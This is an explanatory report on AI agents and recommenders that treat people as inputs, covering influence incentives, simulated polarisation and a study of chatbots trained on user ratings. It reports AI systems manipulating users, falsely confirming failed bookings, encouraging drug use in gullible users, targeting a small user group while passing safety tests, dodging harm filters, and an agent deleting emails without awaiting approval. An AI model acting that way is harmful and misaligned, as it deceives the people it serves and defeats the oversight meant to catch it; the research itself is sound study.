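# AI agents that act for companies, and the risk of people becoming passive inputs to automated systems

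## What does it mean for people to become inputs to a company's AI agent?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as sending messages, calling other programs, filling in forms and buying things. Most current agents run on a large language model, the same kind of system that powers a chatbot. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University, explains that a chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt, while the user of an agent hands over a goal and lets the software choose the steps.

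Companies now use AI agents to sell, advise, set prices, negotiate and make decisions. Researchers and consumer advocates worry that the people these agents deal with will become inputs to the process, much like stock or electricity. For example, an agent can use a shopper's money, clicks, data and consent to meet a sales target, but it has no built-in reason to consider what the shopper thinks of that target.

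### The people around an agent

A retailer that sells washing machines online might put a sales agent in its chat window, where a shopper whose old machine has broken down writes to it. The developer is the company that built the underlying model, perhaps an AI laboratory that doesn't know of the retailer. The retailer is the deployer, the company that puts the agent to work and sets its goal. It is also the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for, even if the shopper feels well served. The shopper is the user, the person who interacts with the agent. A third party is anyone the agent affects who is neither its principal nor its user, such as the shopper's flatmate, whose working hours came up when the shopper picked a delivery slot.

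The user and the principal can be the same person. If the shopper sends her own agent to find a washing machine, she is both, at least formally. Amazon's "Buy for Me", introduced in April 2025, buys goods from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in the Amazon app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of "Alexa for Shopping", which draws on a person's shopping history, preferences and audio data. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against others, or whether profit margins and advertising deals affect its recommendations. They identify a motive for Amazon to steer shoppers, but no proven case of it doing so.

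The word "agent" adds to the confusion. In *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, starts from the ordinary definition of an agent as someone who "acts for or represents another". Estate agents and lawyers owe duties to their clients on that basis. AI agents owe no duties to anyone, because the law treats software as an instrument of the person who uses it. Genasci Smith and colleagues also doubt that the common law would place such a duty on developers or deployers, because legal agency requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. The Open Markets Institute distinguishes the question of whom an agent serves from AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as humans intend. For example, the retailer's agent may do exactly what the retailer intends and still sell the shopper the wrong machine.

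### Why the shopper is part of the environment

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The agent's environment is everything outside it that its actions can change.

In the shop, an action is the next message or the offer of a discount. The reward might be the profit on a sale, or zero if the shopper leaves. The policy is the agent's rule for what to do in each situation. It determines how likely the agent is to recommend the more expensive model, cut the price or ask another question, given the conversation so far and the current stock. Training the agent means changing this policy.

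The horizon is how far ahead rewards count. A common way to write down what the agent maximises is a sum in which later rewards weigh less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that pushing an unnecessary warranty earns £40 today and loses the customer for good, while honest advice earns £10 today and £10 on each of five later visits. If γ is 0.5, honest advice is worth about £20, which is less than the £40 from pushing the warranty. If γ is 0.9, it is worth about £47, which is more. In both calculations, the shopper's interests matter only as far as they affect the retailer's takings.

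The theory treats the shopper as part of the environment for a purely formal reason. It defines the environment as everything the agent doesn't set directly, and the agent directly sets only its own outputs. The shopper's replies are therefore part of the environment, along with the stock level and the courier's timetable. The mathematics requires only some rule for how the environment responds to an action, and a person thinking over a purchase meets that requirement as well as a thermostat does.

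Treating a person as part of an agent's environment is harmless in itself. In the same notation, a patient is part of the environment of a system that recommends treatments, and the patient benefits if the reward tracks their health. But a shopper, unlike a stock level, can become more trusting, more anxious or fonder of gadgets. Where such changes raise the agent's reward, the agent has an incentive to cause them, called an influence incentive.

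Many shop agents do not learn from customers in this way. They run on a finished model with written instructions from the retailer. The vocabulary still fits, though more loosely, because a retailer that tries two sets of instructions and keeps the one that sells more is doing by hand what reinforcement learning does automatically.

### Ways of being an input

A shopper's reactions can serve as the reward signal for a retailer's AI agent. The retailer can count purchases, five-star ratings or minutes spent in the chat, and the agent's later behaviour depends on which it chooses. If a shopper gives the chat five stars because it was pleasant, then finds that the machine she bought does not fit under the counter, a retailer that counts ratings but not returns will still treat the chat as a success.

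The agent can also steer her by choosing messages for their effect on what she does. Human sales staff do this too, but an agent can do it using her whole purchase record and in a great many conversations at once.

People also supply data. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that agents may request login credentials, financial records, health information and past correspondence. An agent with access to several of these can infer things the user never disclosed, such as cognitive decline, financial distress or immigration status. Parvez (2026) notes in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that two new consumer agents can access a person's emails, logins and calendar. Meta, Muse's maker, states in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that the agent does not share conversations with Meta's advertising systems, and that people can opt out of having their interactions train its models. People who do not opt out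 therefore supply training data. Third parties also supply information, to a lesser extent. In one of Meta's examples, Muse remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner invitations.

Labour can be an input in much the same way. The retailer's call-centre staff take over conversations the agent cannot finish, and records of how they finish them are good training material for the agent's next version.

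Finally, a person can be an approver. Muse asks permission before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and Meta promises a complete record of what the agent has done and plans to do. Genasci Smith and colleagues stress that such pauses are a design choice, and much depends on whether the developer, deployer or user makes it. The pauses also give people less control than they appear to. By the time the shopper's own agent asks her to confirm, it has compared the machines, picked the seller and perhaps negotiated the price. She sees the machine it selected and may never see the ones it passed over. And approval only works if the agent waits for it. In February 2026, a security researcher at Meta reported that an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source system, had deleted emails from her inbox after she told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval.

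### When an input is passive

A passive input is a person whose reactions, data, labour or approval a system uses, but who has no real say over its aims. Being an input is not in itself harmful. Voters, for example, are inputs to an election, but they also decide its aims.

The shopper can always refuse to buy the washing machine. Refusing protects her money, but it doesn't change the sales target, and the retailer can use the failed conversation to train an agent that words the offer better. Being able to go elsewhere helps her more, as long as there is another shop that doesn't use the same agent, but a person claiming benefits from a public office can't go elsewhere.

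Passivity comes in degrees. Someone who uses Muse sets the task, decides which apps it may open and can withdraw access at any time, so she has considerable say over what it does on a given day, but none over how Meta earns money from it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that the company plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. Meta would then earn money when a shopper buys a new machine but not when she has the old one repaired, even if repair is the best advice.

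### Persuasion and manipulation

Steering is not always objectionable, so it helps to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Persuasion changes a person's mind by giving her reasons that she can examine and reject. Manipulation avoids that examination through deception, pressure or the use of a weakness such as fear or loneliness. Philosophers dispute the exact border, but a rough test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew how and why it was being used. If an agent tells a shopper that one motor has a ten-year guarantee and the cheaper one has two years, learning why the agent mentioned this gives her no reason to discount it. If it tells her "only two left" when there are forty in the warehouse, the claim would stop working once she knew the truth. The case is harder when "only two left" is true but the agent shows it to her, and not to others, because her record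 suggests that she panics. The statement is accurate, but she would probably still object if she knew why she was shown it.

In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025), Pi, Becker and Bettison told AI assistants to manipulate simulated users into making worse decisions in eight kinds of situation. The assistants used flattery, anxiety and reassurance. When one user was considering whether to report unethical behaviour at work, the assistant first praised the integrity of the user's father, then described a report that backfired and ruined a career, and then presented its own, more timid suggestion as the way to protect the user's job and still do some good. Bluntly opposing the user's goal mostly failed. When the assistants planned ahead, users accepted their advice in 36% of scenarios with one extra turn of conversation and 15% without it.

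The users in this study were language models playing personalities from a dataset, so the percentages are weak evidence about human shoppers. The researchers had also instructed the assistants to mislead. The experiment does show that a general-purpose model, once given that aim, can choose manipulation techniques and adapt them to the user without a script.

### How far companies have deployed such agents

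On the seller's side, Meta unveiled an agent for running day-to-day business operations on 3 June 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta enters enterprise AI race with new business agent* (2026). By then, more than a million businesses were using Meta Business Agent to answer customers on WhatsApp and Messenger, Davison (2026) reported in *Meta Business Agent is AI for businesses of all sizes*. That figure counts businesses rather than conversations, so it doesn't measure how much trade passes through the agents. Some agents complete sales with no person in the loop. At the Brazilian rental company Movida, an example Zuckerberg wants others to copy, an agent on WhatsApp handles the entire booking, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents*. WhatsApp Business, Meta's site for merchants, states that its agents "take autonomous action on behalf of a business".

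On the buyer's side, Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, promising it would fill out forms and negotiate for its users. Two weeks later it ranked first in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. Its daily users rose from 2.1 million in early October to 5.2 million by the end of November, according to The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026). Meta brought it to Britain in time for Christmas shopping, and OpenAI's Dots, for paying ChatGPT subscribers, followed in Britain on 2 December. Dots is geared more towards office work; CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among its tasks. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026) names Google's Gemini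 alongside Muse and Dots.

Meta has also offered Muse to small businesses since late September (Hale, 2026, *Meta targets SMBs with Muse AI that can run your business*), so it now supplies agents to both businesses and their customers. But most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money (Sataua, 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*).

There is less evidence for institutions. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite Amazon Connect Health, which automates clinical documentation for healthcare providers, and FedEx, which plans to embed AI in more than half of its core workflows by 2028. They warn that a single faulty ruling on eligibility for public benefits could spread through connected programmes, but they don't name any office that has let an agent make such rulings.

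### Neighbouring risks

The retailer may dismiss its sales staff once the agent works well. That harm is separate from the shopper becoming an input, which happens whether or not anybody loses a job. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this point to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect machines to displace people in decision making, artistic creation and companionship as well as in paid work, and they hypothesize that many such steps could permanently remove human influence over society.

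Deliberate misuse requires someone who intends harm, such as a fraudster who uses an agent to target pensioners. But a retailer can give its agent an ordinary, lawful sales target without intending any harm. If the agent then steers customers, the steering may come from optimisation that nobody at the company has examined closely.

A shopper can have no say in the purpose of a retailer's AI agents even if every agent follows its instructions and the retailer can switch it off at any time. This differs from a sudden takeover, in which AI systems outmanoeuvre human institutions or turn on them together. Kulveit and colleagues assume no coordinated attempt by AI to take power.

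## Why would an agent gain by changing its users?

Most of the formal work on influence incentives concerns recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products a person sees. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can raise its score by predicting better or by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict.

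Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. A recommender's data come from its users, so it can change the data by changing who uses it or how those users behave. An outlet that promotes inflammatory stories may drive away moderate readers and keep those with extreme views, which changes the audience even if no individual reader changes. People who have seen a false news story also tend to find it more accurate afterwards, and are then presumably more likely to click on similar ones. A retailer's sales agent could likewise raise its sales per conversation by irritating careful shoppers until they leave or by making them more impulsive.

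Such shifts can be harmless, or even the purpose of a system. A working collision alarm makes its own predictions false because the driver brakes. The recommender is different because its owner wanted it to get better at predicting people, but it made people easier to predict instead, and the accuracy score doesn't show which of these happened.

### How an incentive can stay hidden

An incentive can exist without affecting what a system does. Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present when some behaviour would raise the system's score. They call it revealed if the learning method, given enough training and capacity, would produce that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. The system pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

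If some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others, an article recommender has an incentive to drive the rest away. This incentive stays hidden if the training method scores each recommendation only on the click that follows, because the score doesn't account for next month's audience. A method that compares results over several months could reveal the incentive. Even then, the recommender may not act on it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles make people leave.

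A company may therefore have a well-behaved system without knowing what keeps it that way. To show how easily this can change, Krueger and colleagues built "unit tests", environments so small that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive that its training reveals. In one of them, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward in each round depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

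| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Compared with cooperating, defecting always earns half a point more in the current round and one point less in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −½. With γ set to 0, only the current reward counted, so the intended behaviour was to defect. Cooperation here represents giving up reward now to improve one's own future conditions, as a recommender would do if it cultivated more predictable users.

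Ordinary learners defected, as intended. The researchers then added an outer training loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and compares their scores at intervals. After each comparison, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to the training settings. The rewards did not change, yet in large populations cooperation often took over. Learners that happened to cooperate had better conditions by the time of the comparison, so they scored higher and the outer loop copied them. A test built on a simple forecasting task gave the same result.

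A learning algorithm can also reveal the incentive without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. With γ at 0 and no outer loop, it still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that tends to repeat its actions mostly cooperates just after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher, so its estimate of the value of cooperating includes the benefit of those favourable conditions.

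A retailer that keeps whichever version of its sales agent sells more is running its own outer loop. If each version serves a separate group of customers for a few months, the comparison also reflects any changes each version caused in its customers during that time.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

If a system can change what people want, it is not obvious which of their wants it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem by extending the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and one fixed reward function. The paper's Dynamic Reward MDP adds a set of cognitive states, written θ (theta). A cognitive state includes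 everything inside a person that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. The system's action affects the next cognitive state as well as the next state of the world, so the system can change the standard by which the person judges it.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his natural state at the next step. The rewards are as follows:

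| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Influenced Bob | +100 | −100 |

The values for doing nothing come from the paper's appendix, which sets out a second example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and his current self judges each step. If the system always shows him conspiracy theories, the first step scores −100 and every later step scores +100, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1) over H steps. If the system always does nothing, the total is 10H.

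| Steps | Always influence | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing the user earns the agent more reward at any horizon above two steps. The appendix also lists influence as optimal at every horizon, which does not fit these numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the first. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, some horizon is long enough to make the change optimal, because the agent gives up reward once to change the person and keeps gaining afterward.

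Even if the numbers are right, concluding that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist assumes that a point awarded by natural Bob is worth the same as one awarded by influenced Bob, which philosophers and economists dispute. Letting natural Bob object more strongly as the horizon grows doesn't help, because influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response.

In the appendix example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she does not want the nudge. Once energised, she approves of nudges, including those she gets when tired. The reward numbers are the same as in Bob's case, but many people would approve of the trainer and condemn the conspiracy theories. A rule that uses only the reward numbers cannot distinguish the two cases, so the designers have to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate.

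### Judging by today's tastes

The calculation for Bob uses what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. If R(a, θ) is the reward for action a as judged by a person in cognitive state θ, the system maximises

R(a₀, θ₀) + R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + …

Recommenders that learn from clicks come close to this, since each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. An alternative is to let the person at the start judge everything that follows. This is initial reward:

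R(a₀, θ₀) + R(a₁, θ₀) + R(a₂, θ₀) + …

With initial reward, the system gains nothing by making Bob easier to please later, and if he starts in his natural state, it leaves him alone. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it will always show him conspiracy theories. If he drifts out of the belief by chance, the best policy is to draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their example is a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then keeps encouraging those patterns, though he might have come to question them. Asking the user again later may not help, because he may simply confirm the views the system has kept in place.

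A system that optimizes for people's initial preferences can also push them away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition coaxes him into becoming a poet and keeps him at it, however unhappy he becomes.

### A simulated news feed

These examples show which policy is best in theory, but not whether an ordinary learning algorithm would find it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) tested this in a simulation. The recommender made 30 successive recommendations to a simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. Each user started with a set chance of clicking on each source. The "strong left" user, for instance, started with a 40% chance of clicking on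 left-wing items and a 10% chance of clicking on the others.

The researchers added one rule about how users change. When a partisan user saw content from the opposing side, she became more likely to click on her own side's content afterwards, up to a limit of 75%. They based this rule, in heavily simplified form, on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media hardened people's positions. They trained the recommender with basic Q-learning, which provably converges on the best policy, so if it had left users' opinions alone, poor learning could not have been the reason.

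The recommender polarised four of the five users. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out her leanings. It then showed her mostly right-wing content, though she seldom clicked on it. In the second half it switched to left-wing content, which she now clicked on more often than she would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The fifth user was a centrist whose tastes it could not usefully shift, and it mostly showed him what he already liked. It used the same strategy with users who had not been part of its training.

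Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. It is learnable when a system could get more reward by influencing a user's opinions. A system exploits it when its recommendations differ from those it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on opinions. This second condition is stricter than showing that users changed, because the change must have shaped what the system learned to recommend.

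The researchers wrote the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result is not evidence of how real people respond. It does show that a standard algorithm rewarded only for clicks can find such an effect and build a three-stage strategy on it. A much cruder policy, which recommended sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful one, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the algorithm repeatedly settled on tampering despite this milder alternative. The similar rewards also suggest that ruling out tampering would have lost the platform few clicks, at least in this small simulation.

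Users can partly protect themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who change how they click as their opinions drift. In the model, the platform earned most from users who kept clicking by a fixed rule. For most recommendations, those users ended up worse off than users who adjusted their clicking to limit the drift. A company's gain from influencing people therefore depends partly on whether those people notice and react.

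### Shorter horizons, rotation and penalties

Converting Bob takes three steps to produce a net gain, so a shorter horizon looks like a simple remedy. Carroll and colleagues find that it can help in two ways. A system that looks only a few steps ahead cannot learn forms of influence that take many steps, and it has less time to make up for what it loses by using the forms it can learn.

But a short horizon also leaves out long-term harm. A misleading headline gets a click today but damages the reader's trust. A system that counts only today's click will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it, just as a retailer who expects repeat visits does better not to push an unnecessary warranty. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a long horizon discourages only influence that people come to resent, such as clickbait.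 It encourages influence that they come to like, such as Bob's conversion, so no single horizon prevents both.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy aimed at outer loops, called context swapping. It trains several learners in parallel and moves them between copies of the environment, so a learner that gives up reward to improve its surroundings leaves the benefit to its successor. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a small population that the outer loop compared after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

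Context swapping failed in their more realistic test, a simulated news recommender. Each article increased a user's interest in its topic and also affected how likely users of that type were to come back. The researchers built these shifts into the simulation, so every recommender caused some. The experiment measured whether an outer loop made them larger. Recommenders with the outer loop became accurate sooner, but they also changed their users' interests faster and further. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, those with an outer loop caused less shift than those without one, which suggests that an influence incentive may have no visible effect until a system is fairly capable.

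Even where rotation works, it would be awkward for many products. A shop could send a returning customer to a different version of its agent on each visit, but a personal assistant is useful largely because it stays with one person and remembers her.

A more direct approach is to subtract points whenever the system changes a person's preferences. Calculating this penalty requires knowing how the person would have changed without the system, which nobody can observe. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider a related idea, scoring recommendations against a model of the user's tastes instead of her clicks. If she then becomes interested in politics on her own, the system will keep withholding political news because its model is out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans credit Carroll and others with some progress in separating natural change from change the system induces, but regard the problem as unsolved.

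Penalizing an agent for any change in its users would also discourage good teaching and sound advice. Krueger and colleagues would rather a system have no incentive to change people's preferences than have an incentive to preserve them, since people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

### Eight ways to decide whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give a system whose users can change. Each objective implies a different view of whose judgement should count.

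| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in present tastes, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been at each moment without the system | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
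| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system leaves her development unchanged | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with later steps ignored | Chooses clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designers declare correct | Somebody must choose that state, and the system may still push the person away from it |
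| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach | Often permits only doing nothing |

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is the paper's own proposal. It accepts a policy only if every version of the person that could arise would find it at least as good as doing nothing. From those policies, it picks one that cannot be improved for one version without becoming worse for another. This allows beneficial influence as long as all versions agree on it. The rule lets natural Bob veto the conspiracy theories, as intended, but it also lets tired Diana veto the personal trainer.

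The failures all arise because a person's judgement can change and the system can influence how. If the system answers to a person whose judgement it can change, it may gain by changing that judgement. If it answers to one fixed version of the person, it may hold her to views she would have outgrown, or the designers must decide which version is right. If it needs the agreement of every version, or must not affect her development at all, it can often do nothing useful.

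The examples prove only that each of the eight objectives fails in some case. One of them may still work well enough in a narrow product with an uncontroversial purpose. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for this reason, noting that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. They also point out that their analysis assumes that designers care only about users' welfare, whereas companies build real systems under commercial pressures that often conflict with it.

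*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a recent successor, starts from the view that influence is unavoidable and often fine, and agrees that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. It would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only through policies that respect limits on how the person changes. One limit is on conflict between the person's short-term wants and longer-term commitments. Another is on how far the person would reject the whole course of events in hindsight. Taken alone, the second limit would allow Bob's conversion, because influenced Bob is glad of it, so the framework depends heavily on the further limits it proposes on manipulation. Whoever applies the framework must decide the size of each limit, and a system can only infer the mental states being limited. The paper is a theoretical sketch and reports no experiments.

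Kanwal and Tran also separate the action an algorithm selects from the setting in which people encounter it, such as how the system frames options and asks for input. Designers and institutions control the setting. For a retailer, this means some of the influence on shoppers comes from its staff's decisions about the chat window, which they can change without retraining the agent.

### Evidence from real recommenders

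This theory doesn't show that any deployed system has found an influence incentive or is acting on one. The models rely on assumptions about how people change, and the simulations have those assumptions built in. Experiments with real users can at least test whether recommenders change people at all.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of the social network X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and shifted towards conservative positions on policy and current events. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Their combined index of political attitudes shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, which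 is small for an individual but could matter across a platform of that size. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not change detectably.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram had likewise found that political attitudes stayed the same when researchers switched the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was gone. Bob, by contrast, returns to his natural state as soon as the system stops. If influence on real users lasts after the system stops, a company needs to change a user only once to keep the benefit, and an off switch protects people less than it seems to.

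The experiment measured the feed's effect on people, which could have several causes. The feed may show activists' posts because they attract clicks, or because the platform's owner favours them. Or it may have learned during training to change users' views because that makes them click more. Only the last would be an influence incentive, and the experiment was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

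Audits of what a feed contains have a similar limit. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024, each operated by a language model playing one of 14 characters. The algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed. For right-leaning characters, it also held back left-leaning posts. The characters' views were fixed, so changes in those views could not affect the comparison, but the audit also could not detect any effect on a user's opinions.

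*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) changed the ranking in a controlled experiment and found that combining personalisation with a reward for engagement makes audiences more polarised.

That experiment provides causal evidence about the combined effect of the two features. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on consenting social media users in a large field experiment. Four aimed to reduce polarisation and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. Three of the ten prespecified outcomes changed significantly: polarisation, positive experiences on the platform and active time. The researchers conclude that a platform can reduce polarisation without sacrificing engagement. This fits the result from the simulated news feed, where a milder policy earned about as much as tampering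 did.

To show that a real recommender exploits its influence on users, researchers would have to apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, which compares the policy the system learns in its usual training with the one it learns in a setting where its recommendations cannot affect what users want. Outsiders cannot run this test on a commercial feed, because the company controls the training and they see only the outputs. They can come much closer with models they train themselves, as researchers have begun to do with language models.

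## Do language models learn to manipulate when trained on customer reactions?

Companies that run chatbots constantly receive reactions from users, such as thumbs-up ratings, complaints and purchases. Training a model on these reactions is tempting because they cost nothing to collect and come from the company's own customers. The usual method relies on paid annotators, who judge answers against written guidelines. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested what a language model learns from users' ratings instead.

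Researchers already knew that language models tend towards sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them when they need correcting. Williams and colleagues wanted to know whether training on ratings could produce something worse.

### A loop of ratings and retraining

The main experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model to give replies from the first group more often and replies from the second less often. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

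The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), suits this kind of data because it needs only single replies marked good or bad. Other common methods need someone to compare two answers to the same question, which a thumbs-up button doesn't provide. A company could run the same loop by releasing a model, collecting ratings for a few weeks, retraining the model and releasing it again.

The researchers built four settings in which they expected ratings to reward bad behaviour:

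| Setting | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as return to drugs | Support for the wish | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
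| Action advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skip medication | A good experience after doing it | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals a political leaning | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before training, the model behaved well in nearly every case, apart from some of the action advice. With KTO, new behaviour arises only through random variation in the model's replies, so the researchers were surprised that harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The behaviour then grew more extreme. The trained model told a chef with a history of overdose that a small dose of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug would not make much difference. When a restaurant's reservation system was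 down, the model congratulated a couple on their confirmed table, even though the error message included an instruction not to give false information.

Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming, which means getting good ratings in ways that don't serve the user. They avoid the word "tampering" because it suggests a deeper and more lasting change in what people value. The action-advice setting comes closest to the influence incentives described in the theory, because the model raised its later ratings by changing what the user did. In the booking setting, the model only needed to exploit the user's inability to see that the request had failed.

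### Singling out 2% of users

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. That is plausible for bookings, since a false confirmation can fool anyone, but many people in a therapy-like conversation would rate an uncomfortable truth highly. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who rewarded support for harmful wishes, and others who rewarded sound advice. The model saw a short profile of each user's age, job, history and character traits. A gameable user's profile might describe someone who follows suggestions without questioning them.

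Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while behaving normally with the rest. In one comparison, a restaurant owner named Mateo wrote that he had been shouting at his staff and his wife and wanted help to stop. The model suggested looking for the causes of his anger when his profile described him as open to feedback. When the profile said he believed the chatbot was infallible, the model told him to shout more often and said his wife should be more submissive.

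Such targeting follows from the reward, because a model can get good ratings from both groups only by adapting to the profile.

A profile that more or less describes the user as gullible may make the task too easy, so the researchers tried other cues, with half the users gameable. In one version, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had with the gullible profiles. In another version, users had no profiles and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to infer the user's type from the next reply. It still learned the harmful behaviour but made more mistakes. In this version and a similar one with subtly different opening messages, about 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of conversations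 with the other users.

This makes the behaviour hard to find. If a retailer checks its agent by reading 50 random chats, and the agent mistreats 2% of customers, the sample has about a 36% chance of including none of them. Public tests also missed the behaviour. After therapy training with 2% gameable users, the model scored no worse than the original on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test.

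### Safeguards that helped and safeguards that backfired

The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This had little effect on the model's harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the public tests, so a company relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

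The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that scored harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from making them. One user wanted a festival pass and had wondered whether reading subtitles would be tiring. When the ticket system failed, the model trained with the filter agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested watching a shorter film or a trailer first, without mentioning the error. The filter had removed the behaviour it could detect, but the model could still learn a subtler way to avoid a bad rating. Customers would eventually discover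 that a booking was false, but they might never realise that the agent had talked them out of booking.

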